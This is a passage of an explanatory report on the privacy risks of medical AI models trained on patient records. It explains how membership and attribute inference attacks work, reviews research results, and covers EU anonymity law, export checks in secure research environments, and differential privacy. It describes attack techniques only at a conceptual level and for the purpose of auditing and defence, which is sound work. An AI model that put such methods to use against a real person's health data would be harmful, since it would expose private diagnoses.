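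### How membership inference works

Researchers usually test for memorisation with membership inference, an attempt to determine whether a given person's record was in the training data. It relies on a model trained on a record tending to have a lower loss on that record than a model trained without it.

Suppose an attacker has the clotting patient's medical history up to her stroke, queries the stroke model and gets a risk of 35%. This alone doesn't show that the model was trained on her record, since it may have learned from other patients that her disorder is dangerous. So the attacker trains similar models on similar data, half of them with her record and half without it. If the models without her record give risks of 1% to 5%, and those with it give 25% to 50%, the company almost certainly trained on her record. For the man of 70, both sets of models might give 20% to 30%, and the attacker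 couldn't tell whether his record was used.

The likelihood ratio attack, which Dodd and colleagues consider the strongest available, can require more than a hundred comparison models, usually called reference models. Newer attacks need far fewer. Knolle and colleagues attacked two chest X-ray models from a public library using a single reference model that they downloaded ready-made. Their method does not need a graphics processor. The attacks had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The AUC is the chance that an attack rates a random person from the training data as more likely to have been in it than a random outsider. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

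Such averages are a poor measure of the harm to any one patient. Two other rates are more useful. The true positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people outside it whom the attack flags. An attacker can lower both by flagging only the clearest cases.

Two attacks might each be tested on 10,000 people, half of whom were in the training data. The first has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. It flags 3,000 people correctly and 2,000 wrongly, so a flagged person has a 60% chance of having been in the data, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The second has rates of 10% and 0.1%. It flags 500 people correctly and 5 wrongly, so a flagged person has about a 99% chance of having been in the data. Yet the first attack classifies 60% of people correctly and the second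 only about 55%, because the second misses most people who were in the data. For this reason, researchers report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, often 0.1%.

Even a flag from the second attack can be weak evidence if few of the candidates were in the data. The table applies the same rates, 10% and 0.1%, to three groups of 10,000 candidates.

| Candidates who were in the data | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged person was in the data |
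|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (one in two) | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000 (one in ten) | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 10 | about 10 | 50% |

If *p* is the share of candidates who were in the training data, the chance that a person flagged by an attack was in it is *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR), where TPR and FPR are the attack's true and false positive rates. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) uses this formula to argue that published attacks look more dangerous than they are, because researchers usually test them on groups in which half the people were in the training data.

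The share of flagged people who were in the training data also depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who tests a whole town against a model trained on one clinic's patients will mostly flag the wrong people, but will do much better by testing only people they have seen in the clinic's waiting room.

### When everyone is in the data

If a dataset covers a whole population, *p* is 1 and every flag is correct, but the attacker learns nothing from the flags because they already knew that everybody was in the data. With a model like Foresight, trained on nearly everyone in England, an attacker would gain something only by inferring an attribute or recovering a record.

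Full coverage makes attribute inference more dangerous, though. If the former colleague who remembers a woman's twins and her broken wrist entered those events into a generative model, and it produced a diagnosis of bipolar disorder far more often than for similar women, the diagnosis might come from her record. If the model was trained on 5% of the population, the record could easily belong to another woman with the same history. But the colleague knows that a national model's training data included her record, and if no other woman in the country matches, a matching record must be hers.

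Jebreel and colleagues argue more generally that an attacker can infer an attribute with certainty only if the data covers the whole population, the person's known details are unique in it, and the attacker could plausibly have known those details. They see this as a dilemma for membership inference, because when data covers the whole population, everyone is already known to be in it.

### Most patients and the exposed few

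The experiments behind Antti Honkela's comments on Finnish law measured how the risk falls as a dataset grows. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) took an image model pretrained on a large general collection and trained a new last layer on smaller sets of images. Each set was sorted into classes, as a hospital might sort scans into healthy and diseased. They ran the likelihood ratio attack with 256 reference models.

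The attacker's advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples per class. Four times as many images halved the advantage, and a hundred times as many cut it to a tenth. A mathematical proof gives the same rule for a simplified model. The advantage fell much more slowly for the most exposed image, where halving it would take about 13 times as many images.

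The researchers then estimated how many examples would give the same protection as differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to set a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result. At a moderate setting, which caps the true positive rate at about 2.7 times the false positive rate, an average image needed 19,000 examples in each of two classes. The most exposed image needed about 7 million, even at a lenient false positive rate of 10%. At a stricter setting, the numbers rose to 320,000 and 5.5 billion.

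The larger figures are extrapolated far beyond the data, and they concern images rather than medical histories. Still, they suggest that with 60,000 strokes in the company's data, the man of 70 is probably fairly safe, but the woman with the clotting disorder is not.

These results also come from models that had already learned most of what they needed from other data. The Helsinki researchers compared their formula with published results for models trained entirely on the sensitive data, and found those models more vulnerable than it predicted. HIIT draws the same distinction. Developers of health-record models often start from random weights, as the Foresight team did.

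Knolle and colleagues looked for exposed patients in seven clinical datasets, including scans, heart traces and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so each patient was in the training data of about 100 models. They took precautions against overfitting, and the models diagnosed nearly as well as published ones. On average, attacks that tried to tell whether a patient was in the training data did barely better than guessing, but every dataset contained a few patients whose presence could be detected almost perfectly. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle says that privacy has little meaning if it only works on average.

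The number of exposed patients rose steeply with the size of the model. In a set of skin photographs, no patient could be detected almost perfectly from the smallest model, but about one in 10,000 could be from a larger model and one in 1,000 from a much bigger one. That last share rose to one in ten when the researchers gave the model more detailed photographs. Diagnosis also improved a great deal over the same range, so a developer who chooses a small model to protect patients gives up some accuracy.

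Sometimes, though, the extra risk brings no gain in accuracy. For *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used chest X-rays to train small classifiers on top of existing image models. After 30 passes through the data, their larger classifier exposed about 59% of patients, meaning the attack scored at least 0.9 on them. After five passes, it was just as accurate and exposed about 3%. Against the 30-pass classifier, the attack had a true positive rate of 12.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the rates in the worked example are realistic for a badly trained medical model.

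The most exposed patients often belong to the groups least represented in the data. In the emergency department records that Knolle and colleagues studied, patients on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes, appeared more than twice as often among the most exposed 1% of records as in the dataset overall. Patients with cancer appeared 18% more often among that 1% than overall. In data from a bank and a medical survey, *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) also found that the smallest groups were the most exposed.

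Askari and Golnari tested whether some patients are more exposed than others because models pick up their age, sex or race. Within each model, patients whose demographics were easier to read were no more exposed than others, and erasing much of that information did not make the attack less successful. Unusual findings and a lack of similar patients predicted exposure better, but explained only a modest part of it. Removing the race column is therefore unlikely to protect a minority patient whose scans differ from other patients'.

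### Models of whole medical histories

Most of this evidence comes from models that classify images. Researchers have only recently started to test generative models of medical histories, such as Foresight, for memorisation. Most of these tests use MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified American hospital records.

Tonekaboni and colleagues gave a model trained on patient records part of a patient's history and checked whether it would generate a sensitive diagnosis: infectious disease, substance abuse or mental illness. They removed any direct mention of the diagnosis from the prompt. Age alone revealed almost nothing. With the first 50 codes of the history, the model distinguished patients with a mental health diagnosis from others with an AUC of 0.72, up from 0.60 with age alone. For 202 patients, it generated such a diagnosis in more than 30% of its runs, and 72% of those patients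 had one.

These figures don't show how much the model had memorised, because a good doctor would also guess better after reading 50 codes. In one case the model predicted HIV after a very low count of an immune cell, which is a reasonable clinical inference. In another it predicted alcohol abuse, in 31% of its runs, for a 48-year-old when it had little more to go on than a history of falls. To separate memorisation from medical inference, the researchers changed the patient's age in the prompt. If a prediction disappears after a small change, the model has probably learned it from one person's record. In the two cases they describe in detail, the prediction held across similar ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern.

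They also tried prompts consisting of an age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data. Two of these led the model to generate a sensitive diagnosis, but both prompts already contained a psychiatric or addiction code, so an attacker who knew those codes would have learned little.

A model may predict a patient's diagnosis correctly from general medical patterns, without having memorised that patient's record. The clearest way to distinguish the two is to compare training patients with patients the model never saw. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, using a model trained on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV. They had it continue patients' histories for 100 events. With a long history in the prompt, it was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate for training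 patients than for others. When they gave it just enough of a history to single out one training patient with depression, it generated the diagnosis in 16.4% of runs, compared with 16.8% for patients outside the training data.

In their best test, the researchers added a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's history, trained a second model on these records, and checked whether it favoured the right label. Because the labels were random, any success had to come from memorisation. The model's AUC was 0.549 for training patients, slightly but clearly better than chance, and exactly 0.5 for other patients. When the researchers deliberately overfitted a model on only 1,000 patients, it recovered almost every label.

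This is encouraging for models of this type, but the study does not report results for patients with rare diseases, who are likely to be the most exposed. The researchers also caution that their short prompts may have missed diagnoses that appear late in a patient's history.

Hospitals may also train a generative model to publish artificial patient data without releasing the model itself. Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) tested four models that produce intensive care measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. Their paper, *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, describes such models as privacy preserving in its full title. Attacks on the artificial data did no better than chance when a model had trained on more than about 500 patient stays, but some worked when it had trained on fewer.

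That is too strong for a model that leaves a secure environment. The researchers attacked only the artificial data and assumed that nobody outside would have the weights. They also reported average scores, and in the study by Knolle and colleagues, averages hid the patients who were exposed. Some of their attacks were also weak. When they ran the attacks on the real training data as a check, two still failed on time series once there were more than 250 records, so the failure of those two attacks on artificial data under the same conditions proves little.

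### How seriously to take membership inference

Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat in practice. They consider an attack dangerous only if five conditions hold. The training data must make a sensitive disclosure possible, the model must not be overfitted, the model must be accurate enough to deploy, and the attack must be both reliable and practical to run. They reviewed the most influential attacks on classifiers and found that none met all five. They warn that developers who measure risk by these attacks will sacrifice accuracy to prevent something unlikely.

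They count an attack as reliable if at least 95% of its flags are correct when one candidate in ten was in the data. The attack in the worked example narrowly misses this threshold, at 92%, as does the attack on the 30-pass X-ray classifier, at 93%.

Dodd and colleagues, by contrast, call membership inference the standard tool for evaluating privacy risk, partly because other attacks are unlikely to succeed where it fails. If an attacker cannot tell whether the stroke model was trained on a woman's record, the model can hardly have retained enough for someone to reconstruct that record. The test can therefore be useful even if nobody would bother to carry out the attack. Both papers can be largely right, because Jebreel and colleagues are mostly judging membership inference as a harm, while Dodd and colleagues are using it to measure risk.

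The review's judgement about harm is convincing for most patients. An attacker usually needs to have much of a person's record already to test whether it was in the data, and so gains little. The judgement is less convincing for patients like those Knolle and colleagues identified. The models they studied were accurate and not badly overfitted, but a few patients were still almost perfectly detectable. Some could be detected that reliably when the attacker knew only basic facts, such as age, sex, vital signs and the reason for coming to the emergency department.

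The review's standard of certainty is also too demanding. An employer who learns that an applicant's chance of having HIV has risen from 1% to 50% may reject the applicant without waiting for 95%. The argument that the data must cover a whole population does not hold for disease cohorts either, because membership reveals the diagnosis. Few people share the same long medical history, so a matching record is unlikely to belong to someone else.

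Reference models for a national system would be expensive, and an attacker could not get the same records to train them, but these obstacles protect patients less than they might seem to. Knolle and colleagues attacked American X-ray models with a reference model trained on a separate dataset. In the intensive care study, records from other American hospitals helped the attacks as much as unused records from the same source.

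### Small, rare-disease and national datasets

The evidence supports caution with datasets of a few hundred or a few thousand patients. Attacks on the intensive care models succeeded at this scale, and attacks on the deliberately overfitted model recovered nearly every label. Careful training reduces the risk, but in datasets this small, many patients will have no similar records to mask theirs.

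Small datasets are often disease cohorts, so detecting that someone's record was used in training can also reveal their diagnosis. Testing a whole town for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 would still fail. If the test flags 10% of people whose records were used and 0.1% of everyone else, only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The danger comes from someone who already suspects a particular person. An employer who thinks a worker has a one in five chance of having the disease would be 96% sure after a flag. A model trained on a rare-disease register is therefore a poor candidate for release, unless the developer can show that even the most unusual patients are safe.

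When the same patients are part of a national dataset, revealing that they are in it does no harm, but their records are just as unusual as before. If a model trained on data from 57 million people exposed one patient in 10,000, it would expose 5,700 people.

There are reasons to expect national models to memorise less on average. The model that Stibbe and colleagues tested had about 220 weights per patient, and with its published settings, training made several hundred passes through the data. Foresight has about four weights per patient. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Epic, an American health records company, whose training data comes from a collection covering more than 300 million people. That model has about 14 weights per patient, and training made only about two and a half passes through the data. But a model can use its weights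 unevenly, so an average of four per patient does not rule out a few thousand for someone with an extraordinary history.

Epic's developers also left out procedures that occur fewer than 10,000 times and merged uncommon test results into a category called "Other". They did this mainly to keep the model's vocabulary manageable, but it also stops the model from learning or predicting some of the rarest events in patients' records. Such filtering would work against one of the Foresight team's stated reasons for training on everyone, which was to learn about rare diseases.

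Curiosity is available to researchers at organisations that contribute records to the collection. Its evaluation tasks measure how well it predicts deaths, readmissions, test results and new diagnoses, but not memorisation. No memorisation test of Foresight is public either. The most important risk for models trained on tens of millions of patients is attribute inference, but the best evidence on it comes from models trained on a few hundred thousand patients at most.

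## Checking a trained model before it leaves the secure environment

A stroke model may reveal nothing about a 70-year-old man and still expose a woman with a clotting disorder, but airlock staff have to make one decision about the whole file. In EU law, that decision depends on whether the model is anonymous. If it is, data protection law does not apply to it, and the company can copy and sell it like any other software. If it isn't, the weights are health data about patients, and under the stricter reading of the EHDS rule on downloads they could not leave the secure environment.

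### When a model counts as anonymous

The fullest statement of the legal test for whether a model is anonymous is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). In reply to a question from Ireland's regulator, the EDPB said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each one separately. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as a generative model tuned on recordings of one person's voice to imitate it.

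Any other model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, for instance by analysing its weights, or obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

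The test covers every person, so the few exposed patients that Knolle and colleagues found in every dataset could make a model fail even if its average result is good. Whether they do probably depends on what detecting them reveals. Brännvall and colleagues explain that, under the EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026, an inference counts only if it could affect the person's rights and interests and relies on that person's own data. Learning that somebody is in a cancer dataset would count, but learning that they are in a dataset of the whole population would not.

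A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to support the claim with documents. The EDPB wants regulators to look at where the training data came from, whether the developer removed what it did not need, and whether it trained the model in ways that limit overfitting or add noise. The documents should ideally also include the ratio of training data to weights and a record of the attacks tried on the model, who ran them, when, and the results. No single item is decisive, and passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks in that test. A regulator who finds the documents unconvincing may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

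### Anonymous for whom?

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in EDPS v SRB that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the EDPB's draft guidelines follow this ruling in treating the same file as personal data for one holder and anonymous for another.

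Suppose the stroke company wants to send its model to a hospital group that has none of the training records and promises in a contract not to attack the model. Based on the ruling, the company could argue that the model is anonymous in the group's hands, even if a skilled attacker with the right data could learn something from it. The EDPB accepts this sort of reasoning in principle, and its opinion allows regulators to expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one that anybody can download.

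The model file may not stay with the hospital. The EDPB tells regulators to consider unintended reuse and disclosure, and the listings on Xianyu showed that data can end up with people who never signed a contract. If the company publishes the weights, it has to consider what anyone might do with them.

The ruling also leaves data holders with a duty to inform people. The EDPB notes that the SRB still had to tell people, when it collected their comments, who would receive them, because the comments were personal data in the SRB's hands at that time. By the same logic, a hospital that must tell patients who receives their data could not leave out a recipient merely because that recipient can't identify them.

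The draft guidelines also include a test that suits models well, which compares the results of processing the data with and without one person's records. If an inference about the woman with the clotting disorder works only when the company trained on her record, it relies on her data. Membership inference with reference models is one way to make this comparison. The consultation was open until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final text may differ. The law may also change, because in mid-2026 the EU institutions were still negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a reform package that could alter core concepts of EU data protection law, according to Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* (2026).

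None of this binds the UK's regulator, the ICO. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, complain that the ICO accepts that models can leak training data but offers general advice instead of practical guidance and tools. Preen and Smith made the same complaint in 2025. British secure environments have therefore had to work out their own checks.

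### Documents and settings

Suppose the stroke company has trained a decision tree, a relatively simple model that sorts patients by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 70 and whether their systolic blood pressure is above 160. Each patient ends up in a group called a leaf, and the model's risk estimate is the share of patients in that leaf who had a stroke.

The check starts with information from the model's developers. The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) at the University of Dundee, which runs a secure environment, describes the information it wants in its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*. Ideally, developers tell HIC at the start of a project that they plan to take a model out. They describe the training data and how they prepared it, say whether any merging of variables could be reversed, and provide documented code that explains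 the settings. Findata asks for similar information in a questionnaire that applicants must complete before a model may leave, according to Brännvall and colleagues.

Checkers can decide some cases from the documents alone. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, predicts by looking up the most similar patients in its training data, so the model file contains patient records that anyone with the file could find without a sophisticated attack.

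The settings matter because a developer can create a leak just by accepting the defaults. By default, a standard software library lets a decision tree keep dividing patients until a leaf contains only one. The woman with the clotting disorder could then have a leaf to herself, and the model would predict a stroke risk of 100% for anyone who gave the same answers as she did.

SACRO-ML, the free software that Smith and colleagues built for secure environments, warns developers about such settings before they train a model. The environment's staff write their limits, such as the smallest leaf size they will accept, into a file that developers cannot change. If a developer changes a setting after training without retraining the model, the software detects the change and runs attacks on the model.

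Preen and Smith tested whether such warnings work. They trained tree models on six mostly medical datasets, using about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings, and then attacked the models. From one intensive care dataset they derived simple rules for spotting the riskiest fifth of settings, which were mostly deep trees with small leaves. On the other datasets, the rules classified settings correctly 91% to 95% of the time on average. Calling every setting safe would be right 80% of the time, but the rules did catch most of the risky ones.

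Avoiding the risky settings reduced model performance very little. On one dataset, the best model's AUC fell by 0.005, while the attack's AUC fell by 0.13. An access body can therefore reasonably ask a developer who wants a risky setting to show that the model needs it.

### Inspecting the finished model

Once the company has trained its tree, staff can count the patients in each leaf. The rule for tables applies here too, because releasing a model with a leaf of three patients publishes a statistic about three people. Staff also check that the number of patients exceeds the number of values the model learned by at least ten, as for a regression, and look for leaves in which every patient had the same result, which are as revealing as they would be in a table.

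These checks take seconds, and Preen and Smith found that a model which failed all of them was almost always vulnerable to attack. Many models that passed were also vulnerable, so the checks can justify refusing a model's release but never approving it. The comparison is limited because the attack rarely beat guessing by a statistically significant margin when it was allowed very few false alarms. At the strictest level, it did so for only 97 of the combinations.

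Neural networks have no leaves, so Preen and Smith suggest counting how many other training patients receive the same output as a given patient. They tested this only on trees. The rule about the number of learned values is easy to apply to a network, but hardly any large network would pass. Foresight has about four weights per patient, though the ratio is much lower if the checker counts medical events instead.

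### Simulated attacks

If the tree passes, staff run attacks on it themselves. SACRO-ML includes the likelihood ratio attack and two harsher tests, which are meant to approximate attacks that nobody has invented yet. In one of these tests, the attacker is given the model's outputs for patients labelled as inside or outside the training data, and learns to tell the two groups apart. No real attacker would have this advantage. If even this attack does little better than guessing, weaker attacks probably will too.

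The other test covers attribute inference. The program hides one value in a patient's record, such as a psychiatric diagnosis, and tries every possible value to see which makes the model most confident in its prediction. A good model helps to guess some hidden values even for patients outside the training data, so the program compares its success rate on training patients with its rate on other patients. If it recovers the hidden value for 6% of training patients and 3% of others, the ratio is 2, and any ratio above 1 counts as a leak. Staff can then discuss with the company which attributes matter, as a leaked blood group is less serious than a leaked diagnosis.

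These attacks are practical for a tree but not for a large network. Training 100 reference models the size of Foresight, at four days each, would take more than a year on the eight chips used to train Foresight.

Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, looked for a sign of privacy leakage in the weights that would take less computation to check. They trained 44 neural networks on a set of everyday images and 44 on a table of data, attacked each with 64 reference models, and compared the results with measures that need only the weights. The best measure was stable rank, roughly the number of independent patterns in a layer of weights. Networks with a higher stable rank were easier to attack, with a rank correlation of 0.87 for images and 0.60 for the table. The usual warning sign, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data, had lower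 correlations of 0.67 and 0.54.

This works much less well for the patients who most need protection. A combination of stable rank and the accuracy gap explained 82% of the variation in the attack's average success on images, and 62% on the tabular data. For the attack's success at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best combination tested explained only 19% and 16%. The networks were also small and simple, and neither dataset was medical. For now, the method might help staff decide which of a developer's 40 candidate models to attack first, but it could not establish that any of the 40 is safe.

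### What a passed test is worth

At the end of the check, staff can release the model, ask the company to retrain it with safer settings, offer a more limited form of access, or refuse, as HIC reserves the right to do. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. Under such a scheme, a model trained on data from an HIV clinic's patients would face harder tests than one that predicts missed appointments. The paper makes 28 recommendations, from the design of the project to the release, each with a person responsible for it.

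The hardest judgement is how to interpret a failed attack. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the model may be safe or the attack may be too weak, and that every test has a detection limit. Suppose staff run an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% on all two million patients in the stroke data. If the model exposes nobody, the attack will still flag about 2,000 patients by chance, give or take 45. If the model exposes 30 patients, the total will be about 2,030, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

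They recommend checking how well the test itself works. For example, staff could add artificial patient records to the data before training and see how many the attack finds. If it misses most of them, its failure to find real patients is weak evidence that the model doesn't reveal them. Test reports should also give results for the most vulnerable records, not just averages, and somebody independent of the release decision should run the test. Staff can only check the attack's results against the training data while they still have it. An EHDS access body must delete the records within six months of the permit's expiry, so before then it should test any model the company may later want to take out.

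*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends a certificate for each release that records the model's version, the tests and their results, and a date when the approval lapses. This would work for a model that stays under the access body's control, but if the weights were already in fifty clinics, the body would know when the approval had lapsed and could do little about it.

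### Who does the checking

All of this requires staff who can run these tools and interpret the results. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 22 people from 19 secure environments, 16 of them in the UK. Five said their environment allowed users to export AI models, eight said it prohibited this, and five would consider it in future. None knew of any software for checking such exports. Only two used automated tools for checking exports of any kind, and none thought software could replace human checkers.

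Nine of the 22 participants said it was very hard to check algorithms and code, partly because a dishonest user could hide patients' data in the weights. Yet 15 knew of no gaps or security concerns in their export process. Some of them may have felt secure because their environment did not release models. The researchers had invited 73 people, and those who agreed to a two-hour interview about their security may well have been the more confident ones.

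The interviews are several years old, and SACRO-ML has since become available. But the Industry Commons Foundation's *White Paper on Advancing Trusted Research Environments for Healthcare AI*, which discusses the arrival of the EHDS, still lists the secure release of AI models among the tasks that existing environments lack tools for. A British working group set out to develop risk assessment methods and training for this purpose, but DARE UK's *AI Risk Evaluation Community Group* page now marks the group as archived.

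### Differential privacy

The checks described so far look for leaks in a finished model. Differential privacy limits leaks during training, and the limit holds against any attack, including future ones. Let *D* be the company's dataset and *D′* the same dataset without one patient. *M* is a training procedure that involves random noise, and *S* is any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every *S*,

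Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Under this formula, adding one patient can make any outcome only slightly more likely. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much more likely, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ (delta) allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of patients, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen patient's entire record would satisfy the formula with δ at about that level.

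The formula also limits membership inference. An attack's true positive rate can be at most *e*^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. The table applies this limit to an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ. The last column assumes that one in ten candidates was in the training data.

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate | Highest chance that a flagged person was in the data |
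|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 45% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 86% |
| 8 | No useful limit (the formula gives 298%) | 99% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who flags somebody as being in the training data is more likely to be right than one who guesses, but is still probably wrong. At ε = 8, the guarantee does not rule out an almost perfect attack. Actual attacks usually do much worse than the guarantee allows, so a model trained at ε = 8 may be quite safe, but the access body would have to test the model to find out. According to Brännvall and colleagues, no data protection authority seems to have said which values of ε are small enough.

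In the usual method for neural networks, the training program calculates how much each patient's record would change the weights, limits how much any one patient can change them, and adds random noise to the total. The limit and the noise protect the woman with the clotting disorder by stopping the model from learning much from her record, so the model will probably be bad at predicting strokes in other people with the disorder.

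Adding noise reduces accuracy most for small groups, as a simple count shows. With ε = 1, a program can publish the number of strokes in a group by adding random noise that typically shifts the number by one or two. This barely affects a total of 60,000, but a count of three might come out as one or five. Training is more complicated, but there too the noise is not reduced for small groups.

Brännvall and colleagues report that a strict limit often makes the predictions of large models too imprecise, so developers choose a looser one. Preen and Smith cite research which found that ordinary methods of preventing overfitting often work better in practice than differential privacy. To measure how much accuracy the stroke model would lose, the access body can ask the company to train it with and without noise, and compare the two versions on all patients, on each ethnic group and on people with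 rare conditions. Running the same attack on both versions would show how much protection the noise adds.

The guarantee of differential privacy also covers only one patient at a time. It weakens in proportion to the size of a group, so ε = 1 for one person becomes ε = 8 for eight people. If all eight patients at a small clinic tested positive, the model may reveal that fact. Preen and Smith therefore consider differential privacy a poor defence against this kind of disclosure.

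A developer may also apply the differential privacy guarantee to each document instead of each patient. A patient with 40 discharge letters would have very little protection from a guarantee of ε = 1 per letter. The guarantee also weakens with every release. If the developer retrains its model each year for ten years on many of the same patients and publishes each version at ε = 1, the total ε for someone whose data is in all ten versions could reach 10. Differential privacy also does not stop a model from disclosing what its developer deliberately trained it to produce.

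### Policies in force

Policies on whether a trained model may leave differ widely between secure environments. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), which brings together data from long-running population studies, has the strictest of the three policies in the table. Researchers may train models inside its environment but may never take a model out or bring in a pre-trained one. Adding AI to an approved project also requires new ethical approval. UK LLC expects to relax the import rule as understanding of the risks improves, and says it will follow best practice elsewhere, including the work of the group that DARE UK has archived.

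UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* is the most permissive. Researchers may use the trained model themselves and license it to third parties, but they must return the weights to UK Biobank, which can pass them to other approved researchers. They may not share a model that could reproduce participants' records or generate equivalent ones, real or synthetic. Read literally, this would stop anyone from sharing a model like Foresight, which makes its forecasts by generating artificial medical histories.

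| | UK LLC | HIC, Dundee | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 May 2026 | Undated, in use in September 2025 | Undated, in use in August 2026 |
| May a trained model leave? | No | Yes, if it passes the checks | Yes, unless it can produce participant-level data |
| Who judges the risk? | Nobody needs to | The environment's staff | The researcher |

Under UK Biobank's policy, researchers who want to share a model decide for themselves whether it can reproduce records, and the policy does not prescribe a test. UK Biobank also relied on researchers' own judgement about files on its platform before the Xianyu listings. The airlock it is now building would let its staff check models trained on the platform.

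UK Biobank also forbids researchers from putting participants' data into publicly available generative AI tools, directly or indirectly. A researcher who pasted 50 rows into a public chatbot to find an error in some code would break this rule. So would one who posted data on GitHub, because AI developers collect training material from such sites. UK Biobank can enforce the rule by technical means only inside an environment without internet access, because someone with a downloaded copy can paste rows into any website.

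### Using a model without releasing it

An access body that does not trust its tests can still let people benefit from the model by keeping it in the secure environment and bringing new data to it. If a hospital in another region wanted to know whether the stroke model works for its patients, it could send their coded records there. The company's staff would run the model on the records and take out only the accuracy figures, which checkers already know how to review.

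The body could also let doctors query the model. A GP's computer would send one patient's details and receive a stroke risk, while the weights stayed on the operator's servers. The operator could decide who has access, limit the number of queries and shut the service down. Brännvall and colleagues note that an attacker can still spread queries over many accounts, that attacks can succeed even when the service returns only a label such as "high risk", and that an attacker who saves the answers can analyse them years later with better methods.

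If the company runs the service on its own servers, the weights have already left the secure environment, and the access body has released them to one recipient rather than to the public. This may be acceptable, but it requires the same check as any other export.

Researchers such as Smith and colleagues object that a ban on exporting models harms science by preventing others from reproducing results. The usual reply is that nobody can publish the patient records either, and that other scientists can apply for a permit and repeat the work in the same environment, as long as the operator has kept the model and the data. Repeating the work would let them find a programming mistake, though in Finland they might wait six to twelve months to start.

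The reply does not address the need to test a model on different patients. A stroke model trained in one country may fail in another where doctors record diagnoses differently, and the best way to find out is to run it on records there. If both countries' environments had UK LLC's rules, neither could test the other's model, because models could not leave or enter either environment.

The objection about patient care is stronger still. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* that researchers who train a model in a secure environment will most likely want to export it and use it. Operators built these environments for approved researchers working on fixed datasets. A query service for GPs would need to answer within seconds, run at night and on weekends, and accept the details of patients who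 never took part in research. An access body could pay for such a service, but it would then be running clinical equipment for a private company.

The company could instead leave the model inside the secure environment and publish its findings. A table is enough to answer its research question of whether ten years of readings predict strokes better than the latest one does. The company may even be able to reduce its findings to a formula with a dozen coefficients. Checkers have rules for such formulas, and one based on two million patients would pass easily. If the formula predicted strokes nearly as well as the large model, GPs could use it without any of these precautions, although it would probably give them very little information about a 46-year-old with a rare clotting disorder.

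## What can be enforced after a model is released

Suppose the stroke company keeps its large model, the access body concludes that the model is anonymous, and the weights leave the secure environment. Data protection law, including its principle of purpose limitation, then no longer applies to the weights. The permit still states the purpose, but it is addressed only to the company. Anyone else who obtains the weights may use them for another purpose unless a contract or a special statute forbids it.

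Testing for anonymity does not solve this problem, because it protects only the two million patients whose records the company used. If an insurer later uses the model to score someone, she was probably not one of those patients, and the score can raise her premium even if the model has retained nothing about anybody.

### Delphi-2M

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a published model of the same general kind as Foresight. It was trained on the diagnoses, sex, weight, smoking and drinking of 402,799 UK Biobank participants. It forecasts more than 1,000 diseases and can generate possible future health histories for one person, one event at a time.

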